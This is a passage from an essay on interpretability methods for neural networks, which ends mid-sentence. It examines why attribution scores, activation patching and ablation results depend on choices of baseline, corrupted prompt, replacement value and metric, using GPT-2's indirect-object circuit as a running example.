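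The appeal to intuition is the main problem for neutrality. Anyone who runs KernelSHAP with the same settings on the same network will get nearly the same scores, because only the random sampling varies. But if people keep the method whose scores match what they already believed, their beliefs determine which evidence they report. Someone who expects age to matter and someone who expects prior offences to matter could each find a respectable method whose scores fit their expectation.

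Making attribution methods agree does not reliably resolve their disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that different methods agree more about them, with an adjustable level of disagreement. The trained network's explanations conflict less, but this does not show which method was right about the original network.

### Tests that can disqualify a method

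Although people cannot check scores against a correct answer, they can check whether the scores depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for saliency maps, which are pictures of the scores for all pixels. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even though the network had lost everything it had learned.

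They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its arbitrary label. A user who saw only the map might have found it convincing.

After the researchers randomised several layers, people could still make out a bird in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input. Both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the maps. But the signs of the scores had become scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed scores and the originals fell to zero almost at once.

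If a map stays the same when the weights are randomized, it cannot be evidence about what training put into them. People can accept this test whatever they think the network is doing, so it is neutral between rival theories. It is less useful for choosing among the methods that pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the tasks to remove possible confounders and found that guided backpropagation also passed. Sturmfels and colleagues had already built a set of digit images on which a method they considered sound produced similar maps for an accurate network and a random one.

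### What a score leaves open about nearby inputs

Even a method that passes these checks may not support the conclusions people draw from it. Users often take a positive score to mean that increasing the input would increase the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score does not guarantee this for any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if a network adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

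The problem arises even for functions of one input, such as *f*(*x*) = *x* and *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*², with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness gives *x* a score of 1 in each case. But at *x* = 1, *f* is rising and *g* is falling. A loan applicant who used this score to decide whether to raise or lower *x* would therefore make the wrong choice for one of the two networks.

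The theorem extends this to large classes of networks. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide which of two patterns of behaviour a network shows near a given input. Sensitivity is now the chance of detecting one pattern when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the other is present, both for the least favourable network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

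specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof requires a baseline some distance from the input and a class of networks, such as ordinary neural networks, that is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther from it.

The theorem covers only the worst-case network, so the networks that people actually train might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if a feature should go up or down, and if the output was sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to guessing in almost every experiment, while plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets. Changing the baseline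 of integrated gradients changed its results, but nobody could have known in advance which baseline would suit the task.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that explanations of single predictions reveal nothing about the function unless one also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. Both results challenge the inference from a correctly calculated score to a claim about what would happen if the input changed. One can test that claim directly by changing the input. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether a sufficiently smooth network is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

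### Missing words in a language model

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers who apply these methods to language models must also decide what counts as the prediction and what counts as a feature. For the sentence about John and Mary, the prediction could be the logit of "Mary" or the probability of a whole continuation, and the features could be tokens, phrases or sentences.

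A black image can serve as a baseline for an image model because it is still an image, but ordinary language models have no equivalent for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that these models never learn to treat a vector of zeros or a padding token as an absence of information. It instead describes a model trained to fill in masked words and uses the mask as the baseline. This choice is better motivated because the mask appears constantly in training, but it gives only one of several possible comparisons. Masking "John" shows what the name adds compared with no information, while replacing it with "Alice" shows what it adds compared with a different name.

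A baseline unlike the model's training inputs can distort the scores. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients from a vector of zeros assigned too much influence to early words and obscured "Columbia", the word that carried the relevant meaning. That judgement rests partly on intuition about which word should matter. Even without that intuition, there is reason to distrust the scores, because the gradients are large near the zero vector, where the model has had no training, and they dominate the total.

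Some attribution methods have biases that don't come from the model being explained. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on language classifiers, partly with artificial sequences of full stops and commas. Integrated gradients spread scores more evenly across positions than plain gradients did, but scored full stops higher than commas. Two researchers who used different methods on the same classifier could therefore disagree about how much a comma mattered, even if they agreed about how the classifier worked.

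### Attribution patching as an estimate

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, differs from the other methods in having a right answer to aim at. Its target is the exact effect from activation patching, *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*), where *M* is the measured output and *a* + δ replaces the activation *a*. Measuring it takes a separate run for every part of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradients:

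estimated effect = gradient of *M* at *a* · δ.

This estimate is exact only if the output responds linearly. Suppose the two inputs of the multiplying function are activations with values 2 and 3, and a researcher replaces both with zero. The output changes by −6, but the estimate is 3 × (−2) + 2 × (−3) = −12. The estimate is wrong because it uses the gradients at the starting point, while shrinking either number reduces the effect of changing the other.

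Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact effects in five families of language models. For the five parts with the largest effects, the average error was between about 7% and 69% of the range of the exact effects, depending on the model and task. It was 18% for GPT-2 on the indirect object task. In one example from that task, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest exact effect but ranked 27th by estimated effect, so keeping only the top 20 heads by estimate would have left it out of the circuit.

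They also propose a correction for how the gradient changes along δ. In the multiplying example, this adds 6 to the estimate of −12, which gives the exact answer, −6. For GPT-2 on the indirect object task, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five small steps reduced it to 3%. For Pythia-410M, another small language model, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, though five steps brought it down to 18%.

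Researchers can also test their explanations of these errors. Nanda had suspected that LayerNorm caused many of them, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the estimates were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 small retrained to work without LayerNorm than in the ordinary model. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that only four parts of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and that the errors were similar across sets of prompts, so a few exact measurements could correct many estimates.

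An attribution method that gives accurate estimates in one model may not do so in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.089) between estimated and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. When the researchers altered words for directions, the estimate was strongly positive and the exact effect was negative. Further measurement of the network can settle this disagreement because both sides agree that the estimate should match the result of an intervention. They still have to agree on the replacement value, because it also affects the exact result.

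### Attribution graphs and replacement models

All four methods in the table agree when the function is linear and the baseline is zero. For 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ at (2, 3), each method gives both inputs a score of 6. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) take advantage of this in *Circuit Tracing*. They built a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder substitutes for a language model's MLPs. The transcoder is a second network, trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

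*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a local replacement model that, for a given prompt, keeps the attention weights at their original values and makes the residual stream linear. One can then split the input to each feature and logit into contributions from earlier features. These contributions form the edges of an attribution graph, with features as nodes. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph does not show why a head attended to one word and not another.

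The graph describes the replacement model, so it is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the two compute in the same way. Where the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, researchers add the difference as an error node, which makes the totals match on that prompt but doesn't explain the difference. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training transcoders, reports that its transcoders for GPT-2 and a small Llama model explain about 70–80% of the variance in the outputs they imitate. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

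Researchers also use two scores to measure how much of the influence in a graph passes through features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score, which is not the same as completeness in integrated gradients. The choice of score can affect whether researchers notice a problem. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact stored in a model's weights but kept the transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only 0.06. The error nodes had absorbed much of what the transcoder could no longer represent.

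*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds that reproducing each MLP's output is different from reproducing the whole model's behaviour, and that changes to the replacement should have the same effects as changes to the original. Researchers can check both. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared circuits in models of four sizes whose transcoders differed in design, so a difference between circuits could have come from the transcoders. The paper tested this for the smallest model and found that the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. That makes a poor transcoder a less likely explanation, although two models can agree on the next token and reach it differently.

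Attribution graphs thus avoid much of the disagreement between methods, but the researcher now makes choices when building the replacement model. Ines and Ravi would get the same graph from the same transcoder. But if Ravi doubts that the original model works with sparse features, he can accept every number in the graph as true of the replacement and still deny that the graph describes the original.

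### Different methods as answers to different questions

A defender of attribution could say that the methods never contradicted each other. Integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 3 from the baseline (0, 0) and 1.5 from (1, 0). Both can be true, just as a town can be 3 miles from one village and 1.5 miles from another. The scores seem to conflict because people say how much *x*₁ "contributed" without naming the method and the baseline.

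Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this reply a mathematical form. They show that eight popular methods, including all four in the table, do the same kind of thing. Each finds the simple function *g*, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that best matches the network *f* over a chosen neighbourhood of the input:

*g* = the simple function with the smallest average mismatch with *f* over the neighbourhood.

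The methods differ in which points around the input they use and in how they measure the mismatch. Plain gradients use points extremely close to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline uses copies of the input scaled by every factor between 0 and 1. Occlusion uses copies with one feature changed, and KernelSHAP uses copies with many combinations of features removed.

In the multiplying example, the local gradients at (2, 3) are 3 and 2, while the average gradients on the way from (0, 0) are 1.5 and 1. For a small change, such as raising *x*₁ to 2.1, the local gradient correctly predicts that the output rises by 0.3, while the average gradient predicts only 0.15. For the whole change from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the average gradients correctly give 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 6, while the local ones give 12.

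Han and colleagues also prove that, unless a network is itself simple, no simple function explains it well in every neighbourhood. If a simple function fits the network well in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the gap between the network and the closest simple function. Such a network therefore has no best explanation until a neighbourhood is specified.

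This reply succeeds as a defence of neutrality in Fodor's sense, since people with rival theories can accept and reproduce a score if its method, baseline and target are stated. But the score may no longer give users the information they asked for. Someone who asks what counted against them in a loan refusal may get a score that compares them with an applicant whose every feature is zero, and they may have no way to tell whether that comparison is relevant.

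One could answer that the original question was incomplete because it didn't specify a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare what happened with a case where that thing was absent. If the applicant wants to know why the bank refused them and accepted a colleague with a similar income, the colleague's details are a sensible baseline. This answer works well when the user can say which comparison they have in mind, but less well when two people disagree about the comparison. Suppose a prompt led a model to give a false answer. An auditor might compare it with the same prompt minus one instruction, and the developer might compare it with an unrelated conversation. They could accept both sets of scores and still disagree about which words were to blame, since the network does not determine which comparison they should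 care about.

Stating the comparison can also make the attribution score unnecessary. If the auditor wants to know whether the instruction made a difference, they can remove it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. Attribution scores remain useful when there are too many parts to test one by one, and researchers can then check the most important results with an intervention.

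## What a patching or ablation result depends on

Researchers can check an attribution score by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output. But they still have to decide which run to change, what to replace the original activation with, and how to score the result. Depending on these decisions, the same attention head can look like the most important one in the network or a minor one.

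### Restoring and destroying information

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is the first systematic study of how such decisions affect activation patching. It describes the method as three runs of a model. In the clean run, the model receives the prompt under study, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to restore that answer.

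Researchers usually report the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. With LD for the logit difference,

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives John the drink. If patching one head raises the difference on the corrupted sentence to 0.7, the effect is 4.2 / 7 = 0.6. An effect of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it restored the clean value.

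The researcher can also do the reverse with the same two prompts, running the clean prompt and inserting an activation from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first procedure denoising and the second noising. Denoising restores information to test whether an activation is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, while noising destroys information to test whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They warn that the two procedures are not symmetric, and use two tiny circuits to show why.

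In both circuits, parts A and B feed a third part that produces the output. An AND gate needs both A and B to work, while an OR gate needs only one of them. A and B both work in the clean run and fail in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run | Destroy A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | Output stays wrong, because B still fails | Output breaks |
| OR gate | Output recovers | Output stays right, because B still works |

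Only restoring activations will miss A and B in the AND gate, and only destroying them will miss both in the OR gate. Restoring a late part also restores the effects of earlier ones. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" even if the head stays corrupted, because the neuron's saved activation already reflects the head's output. But destroying the head's output in the clean run would break the prediction.

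Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far the two procedures come apart. They define a part's interaction with the rest of the network, which works out as

interaction = effect of destroying − effect of restoring.

If a right output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, part A has an interaction of +1 in the AND gate and −1 in the OR gate. The interaction is zero if the effects of the part and the rest of the network on the output are additive.

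In GPT-2 small, the interaction can be nearly as large as the effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs from the indirect object task, with corrupted sentences about three unrelated people. Restoring head 9.9, a Name Mover Head, raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Destroying it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. Nine heads that help locate the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers destroyed their outputs, but only one did when they restored them.

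### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

An ablation with zeros also destroys information, but it does not need a second prompt. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that it measures something different from patching even in a very simple network. In this idealised network, each part adds a number to a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer. Let *c*(donor) be a part's contribution in the run that supplies the activation, and *c*(receiver) its contribution in the run that the researcher alters. Then

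change from patching = *c*(donor) − *c*(receiver),

change from ablation = −*c*(receiver).

The result of patching a part therefore depends on how its contribution differs between two runs, while the result of ablating it depends on its contribution in one of them. Suppose the network has two parts, each contributing 1 in the donor run and −0.5 in the receiver run. The total scores are 2 and −1, and their opposite signs give different answers. Patching either part into the receiver run changes the score to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the answer, so each part looks decisive. Ablating either part in the receiver run changes the score to −0.5, which leaves the answer the same, so each part looks dispensable.

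Conversely, a part that contributes 3 in both runs has no effect under patching, but ablating it lowers the score by 3. So knowing one result does not limit what the other could be.

Khemais ablates parts by editing the network's weights, though for a single part this gives exactly the same result as removing the same directions from its activation. The theorem assumes that parts do not affect one another and that the score is a linear function of their outputs, which is at best approximately true of a real transformer. But the same difference between patching and ablation appeared in a small trained transformer that looked up values in a list. Patching the output of one MLP typically moved the score 104% of the way to the other answer, and it changed the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights behind that output still left 57% of the answers correct.

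Ablation and patching can also suggest different locations in a network for the same function. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Across the layers, ablating head 2 had the largest effect in layer 0, while patching it had the largest effect in layer 6.

### Networks that compensate for damage

Khemais's two parts look dispensable even though no other part of the network changes in response to the ablation. In language models, other parts often change what they contribute. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads, they found eight other heads that then contributed to the right answer, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called such compensation the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that it replaced about 70% of what the network had lost.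 If a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and other heads make up 0.7 after it is ablated, the measured effect is only 0.3.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a way to find backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads. Ablating a dormant backup has little effect in the intact model and much more once the primary heads are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues made similar comparisons for the indirect object task. Destroying head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after they had ablated the Name Mover Heads, as one would expect of a backup. But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which are also labelled backups, had about the same effect in both cases, so on this test they work alongside the Name Mover Heads even in the intact model.

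Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" parts do the same thing before and after an ablation, although the name suggests that they switch on when another part fails. In their account, many are counterweights, which push against an upstream signal in proportion to its strength. When a researcher removes the signal, the counterweight stops pushing, and this looks like repair.

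A single ablation cannot separate these two accounts, because both predict that the output partly recovers. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the upstream signal in steps. They used models that judge whether a statement is true, and paired each true statement with a false one. Their scale, which they call a dose, is +1 at a neuron's value on the original statement, −1 at its value on the partner, and 0 halfway between. If a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the halfway point is 4 and

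dose = (activation − 4) / 2.

Replacing this neuron's activation with the partner's value gives a dose of −1. Setting it to zero gives −2, which overshoots the partner's value by half the distance between the two statements' values. If the neuron's average over a dataset is 5, mean ablation gives +0.5, which moves the activation only a quarter of the way to the partner's value. Researchers might describe all three experiments as ablating the same neuron.

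If a downstream part switches on after damage, its contribution should stay flat until the signal falls to some level and then rise. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = *a* + γ · dose, with γ below zero.

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, for example, the part contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 2 after a complete swap. It changes from opposing the answer to supporting it, although the rule it follows stays the same.

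Across four language models, 68 of the 81 downstream parts that the signal could reach had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the indirect object task also followed the law. They grant that the results show a smooth response but don't show that only a straight line would fit, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. The smooth response is still good evidence against a sudden switch in the parts they tested. People who held either account could accept every measurement, but the two accounts predicted different curves, so the intermediate doses helped to decide between them.

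### How the corrupted prompt and the score affect the result

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making a corrupted prompt. One replaces the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other keeps the words but adds large random numbers to the vectors the model looks up for them.

Zhang and Nanda first tested where GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts. Kevin Meng and colleagues had earlier used random noise and found that the early-to-middle MLP layers were especially important. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers for 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With word replacement, the peak was much less visible. Over several group sizes, the highest value under noise was two to five times the highest value under word replacement. For some arithmetic tasks in another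 model, GPT-J, word replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are false.

On the indirect object task, the two methods picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they scored effects by the probability of the right name, word replacement detected one of the three Name Mover Heads and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads, while adding noise detected no Name Mover Heads and one Duplicate Token Head. Every head that either method detected, however, belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit.

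Noise also made head 0.10 appear to work against the right answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that the head largely stopped attending to the first "John" under noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it does not reach on ordinary text, and they recommend word replacement instead.

When researchers corrupt a prompt by replacing words, the result still depends on which words they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching can reveal only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a corrupted prompt about the Louvre helps locate where the model handles the landmark, while the same prompt in Italian helps locate where it handles the language. Neither would reveal a part that only detects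 that the answer should be a place.

The result also depends on the choice of score. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and almost all the probability is on the two names. If the difference was 0 before, the probability of "Mary" rises from 50% to 88%. If it was 5, the probability rises only from 99.3% to 99.9%. Measured by probability, the head looks important in the first case and negligible in the second, although it adds the same amount to the logit difference in both.

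An ablation can have an effect that doesn't show up in accuracy. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that GPT-2 small got none of a set of addition problems right. No ablation could lower its accuracy on them, but ablations could still make the right answers less probable.

Logit difference avoids both problems, but it can make damage to the model look like partial recovery. In the example with clean and corrupted values of 3.5 and −3.5, a patch that damages the model so badly that it no longer prefers either name brings the difference to zero. The formula then gives an effect of 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, as if the patch had restored half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well.

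### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. Six choices together define such an ablation, and the seven studies that Miller and colleagues compared differed in how they combined them.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
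| What to ablate | A part's whole output, one connection or a complete path |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, a value from another prompt or noise |
| Token positions | All positions or only some |
| Direction | Destroy clean information or restore it |
| Set of parts | The circuit or everything outside it |

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. To measure this, they replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages over sentences about three unrelated people. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where those heads had no role in their description of the circuit.

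Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. When they ablated connections instead of whole outputs, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the circuit's output put the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the full model's did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from individual prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position. Some combinations produced scores below zero, which means the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely. Averaging over more sentences raised the score.

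These differences are a problem for the result because Wang and colleagues described specific connections at specific positions, and the test that best matches this description gave a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues add that Wang and colleagues might have included different connections if they had used other scores.

The arithmetic after the last run can also change the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 4 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 3. One can average first and then divide:

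(2 + 3) / (1 + 4) = 100%.

Or one can divide first and then average:

(2/1 + 3/4) / 2 = (200% + 75%) / 2 = 137.5%.

The circuit's score is its preference for the right name as a percentage of the full model's. Averaging both preferences across prompts before dividing gives 100% to a circuit whose preference is 1 too high on one prompt and 1 too low on the other, because the errors cancel. Dividing on each prompt before averaging gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right name, because dividing by a small number produces a large percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores for the same circuit by dividing first.

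*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also averages before dividing, but first subtracts the score of the fully ablated model, in which every part is replaced by its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model 1, the circuit's faithfulness is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 33%. Without the subtraction it would be 50%.

Miller and colleagues tested whether better methods would eventually converge on the true circuit. They used tiny transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from written code, so they knew each model's algorithm. One of these models calculates, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. To do this, an attention head in the second layer needs the position of each character, which it receives through a direct connection from the input.

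Whether that connection belongs to the circuit depends on the type of ablation. The third character is in third place in every text, so replacing the connection's value with one from another text changes nothing that the head uses, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros removes the information about position, so the connection is then included. Earlier researchers had taken the larger circuit as the correct answer but searched for it with methods that used values from other texts, so the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues matched the correct answer to the type of ablation, all three methods found it perfectly.

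Everyone in this case understood how the model works. They had yet to settle whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task, and further measurements of the model cannot settle that. Ablating GPT-2 small also requires a decision about what counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and with averages if that decision should be taken for granted.

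### Changes in practice since 2025

Some researchers have responded by agreeing on a common test. *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods with fixed corrupted prompts, set metrics and public leaderboards. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a community competition that used MIB and scored each method across circuits of many sizes, so nobody could gain an advantage by reporting only a method's best size. A common test makes methods easier to compare, but it cannot show that its corrupted prompts are the right ones for a given question. *MIB* describes a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important.

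Other papers keep their method and repeat the experiment with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros, notes that zero has no special meaning for a model, and repeats its main experiments with averages. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses averages, then repeats the experiment with zeros and finds that faithfulness varies more with zeros.

Repeating an experiment with different replacement values can overturn a finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they were extracted from than on other ranges. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values came from individual prompts, but it was not significant in any model when they were averages, and it vanished when they were zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the replacement values, not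 from circuits that specialise in particular inputs.

Researchers have also become more explicit about how far their results extend. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, uses replacement values from corrupted prompts in every comparison. It reports that some of the circuits score 0.00 when averages are used instead, and that its connection counts do not imply a circuit would work with everything else set to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues for averages on the grounds that they lead to more complete circuits than patching does. It also reports that its circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies this should make no difference.

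Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard process for recording and checking methodological choices, and they recommend patching with several sets of corrupted prompts. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare.

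### Whether agreement extends to "this head matters"

Attribution scores from different baselines can all be true because they are answers to different questions, and so can the results of different interventions. Destroying head 9.9's output lowers the logit difference by 0.29 on average, and restoring it raises the difference by 2.58. Anyone with the model and the prompts can check both results, and Ines and Ravi have no reason to dispute either.

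The defence holds as long as the protocol describes what the code does. Huang found an existing program that did not do what its users would have assumed. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one list and multiplies it by a matrix. Setting one head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication removes that head. The program set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication, which removes an arbitrary mixture of all 12 heads. Across the model's 144 heads, the scores from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads shared none.

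Huang repeated the experiments and got byte-for-byte identical results. So reproducing a number does not guarantee that it measures the head in question. This is an ordinary mistake, though, and people with opposed theories can find it by reading the code.

Ines and Ravi can agree on the answers and still disagree about which heads matter. If Ines says that head 9.9 matters more than any other and Ravi says that eleven heads matter more, each can cite a correct measurement, because "matters" could mean either sufficient or necessary. Nothing in the network settles which meaning they should use, but their purposes might. Someone trying to disable a behaviour needs to know what breaks it, including after other parts have compensated, while someone asking whether a single part could trigger it needs to restore that part on its own.

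The effect of ablating a head also depends on which other heads are intact, so a claim that a head matters is incomplete without that information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When the circuit is intact, the 118 heads outside it help the model, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, those heads favour the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08.

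One could keep the simple claim for cases where the protocols agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that restoring and destroying give similar results when the clean and corrupted activations are close together, and their experiments fit this. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ in a single word. On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated people. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the three-person sentences was 0.15.

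But similar prompts produce this agreement partly because patching between them tests for less. A sentence with the two names swapped still contains a repeated name, so patching will not reveal heads that detect the repetition. With the swapped names, a list of the top 26 heads would leave out head 5.5, which ranks second with the three-person sentences. A researcher who trusted only the results on which both directions agreed would miss part of the mechanism.

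When people say a head matters, they often also mean that it matters for a particular task, which a large effect does not establish. Huang chose the five heads whose correct ablation most reduced GPT-2 small's confidence on a word-copying task. On new examples, their average effect was 0.41, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads, which confirms that the heads do something. But ablating them also made the model worse at arithmetic, and in a larger repeat of the experiment, the extra damage to copying was no greater than chance could explain. The effect on copying could mean that these heads matter for copying or that ablating them disrupts the model generally, and only the comparison with another task can help separate these explanations.

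A fuller report can change what a head appears to do, as it does for head 10.7, about which Ines and Ravi disagree. In the intact model, destroying the head's output raises the logit difference by 1.25. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues first ablate one S-Inhibition Head, the increase falls to 0.62. When they first ablate the Name Mover Heads, destroying head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 0.27, so the head now helps. Both theories are compatible with this reversal. Without the Name Mover Heads, the model may favour "John" on some sentences, and a head that reduces confidence or suppresses repeated words would then push against "John".

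## Whether an intervention shows the network's own mechanism

Head 10.7 supports the right answer after the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are ablated, but those heads are intact when the model processes a sentence normally. To use this result as evidence about the head's normal role, Ines and Ravi have to assume that the network could have reached the altered state by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this a fundamental assumption and note that researchers often leave it untested. Some experiments, for example, multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

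The natural range of a network is the set of internal states it reaches on ordinary inputs without intervention. An intervention that stays within this range gives the later layers something they might have received anyway, so their response is evidence of how they usually work. The later layers may respond to states outside this range in ways that play no part in ordinary behaviour, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise corruption produces such states.

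### Why mixing two natural states can produce an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues prove that some common interventions are bound to leave the natural range if researchers try enough pairs of inputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin. One input produces (*r*, 0) and another produces (0, *r*), both on the edge of the disc. A researcher who copies the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gets (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

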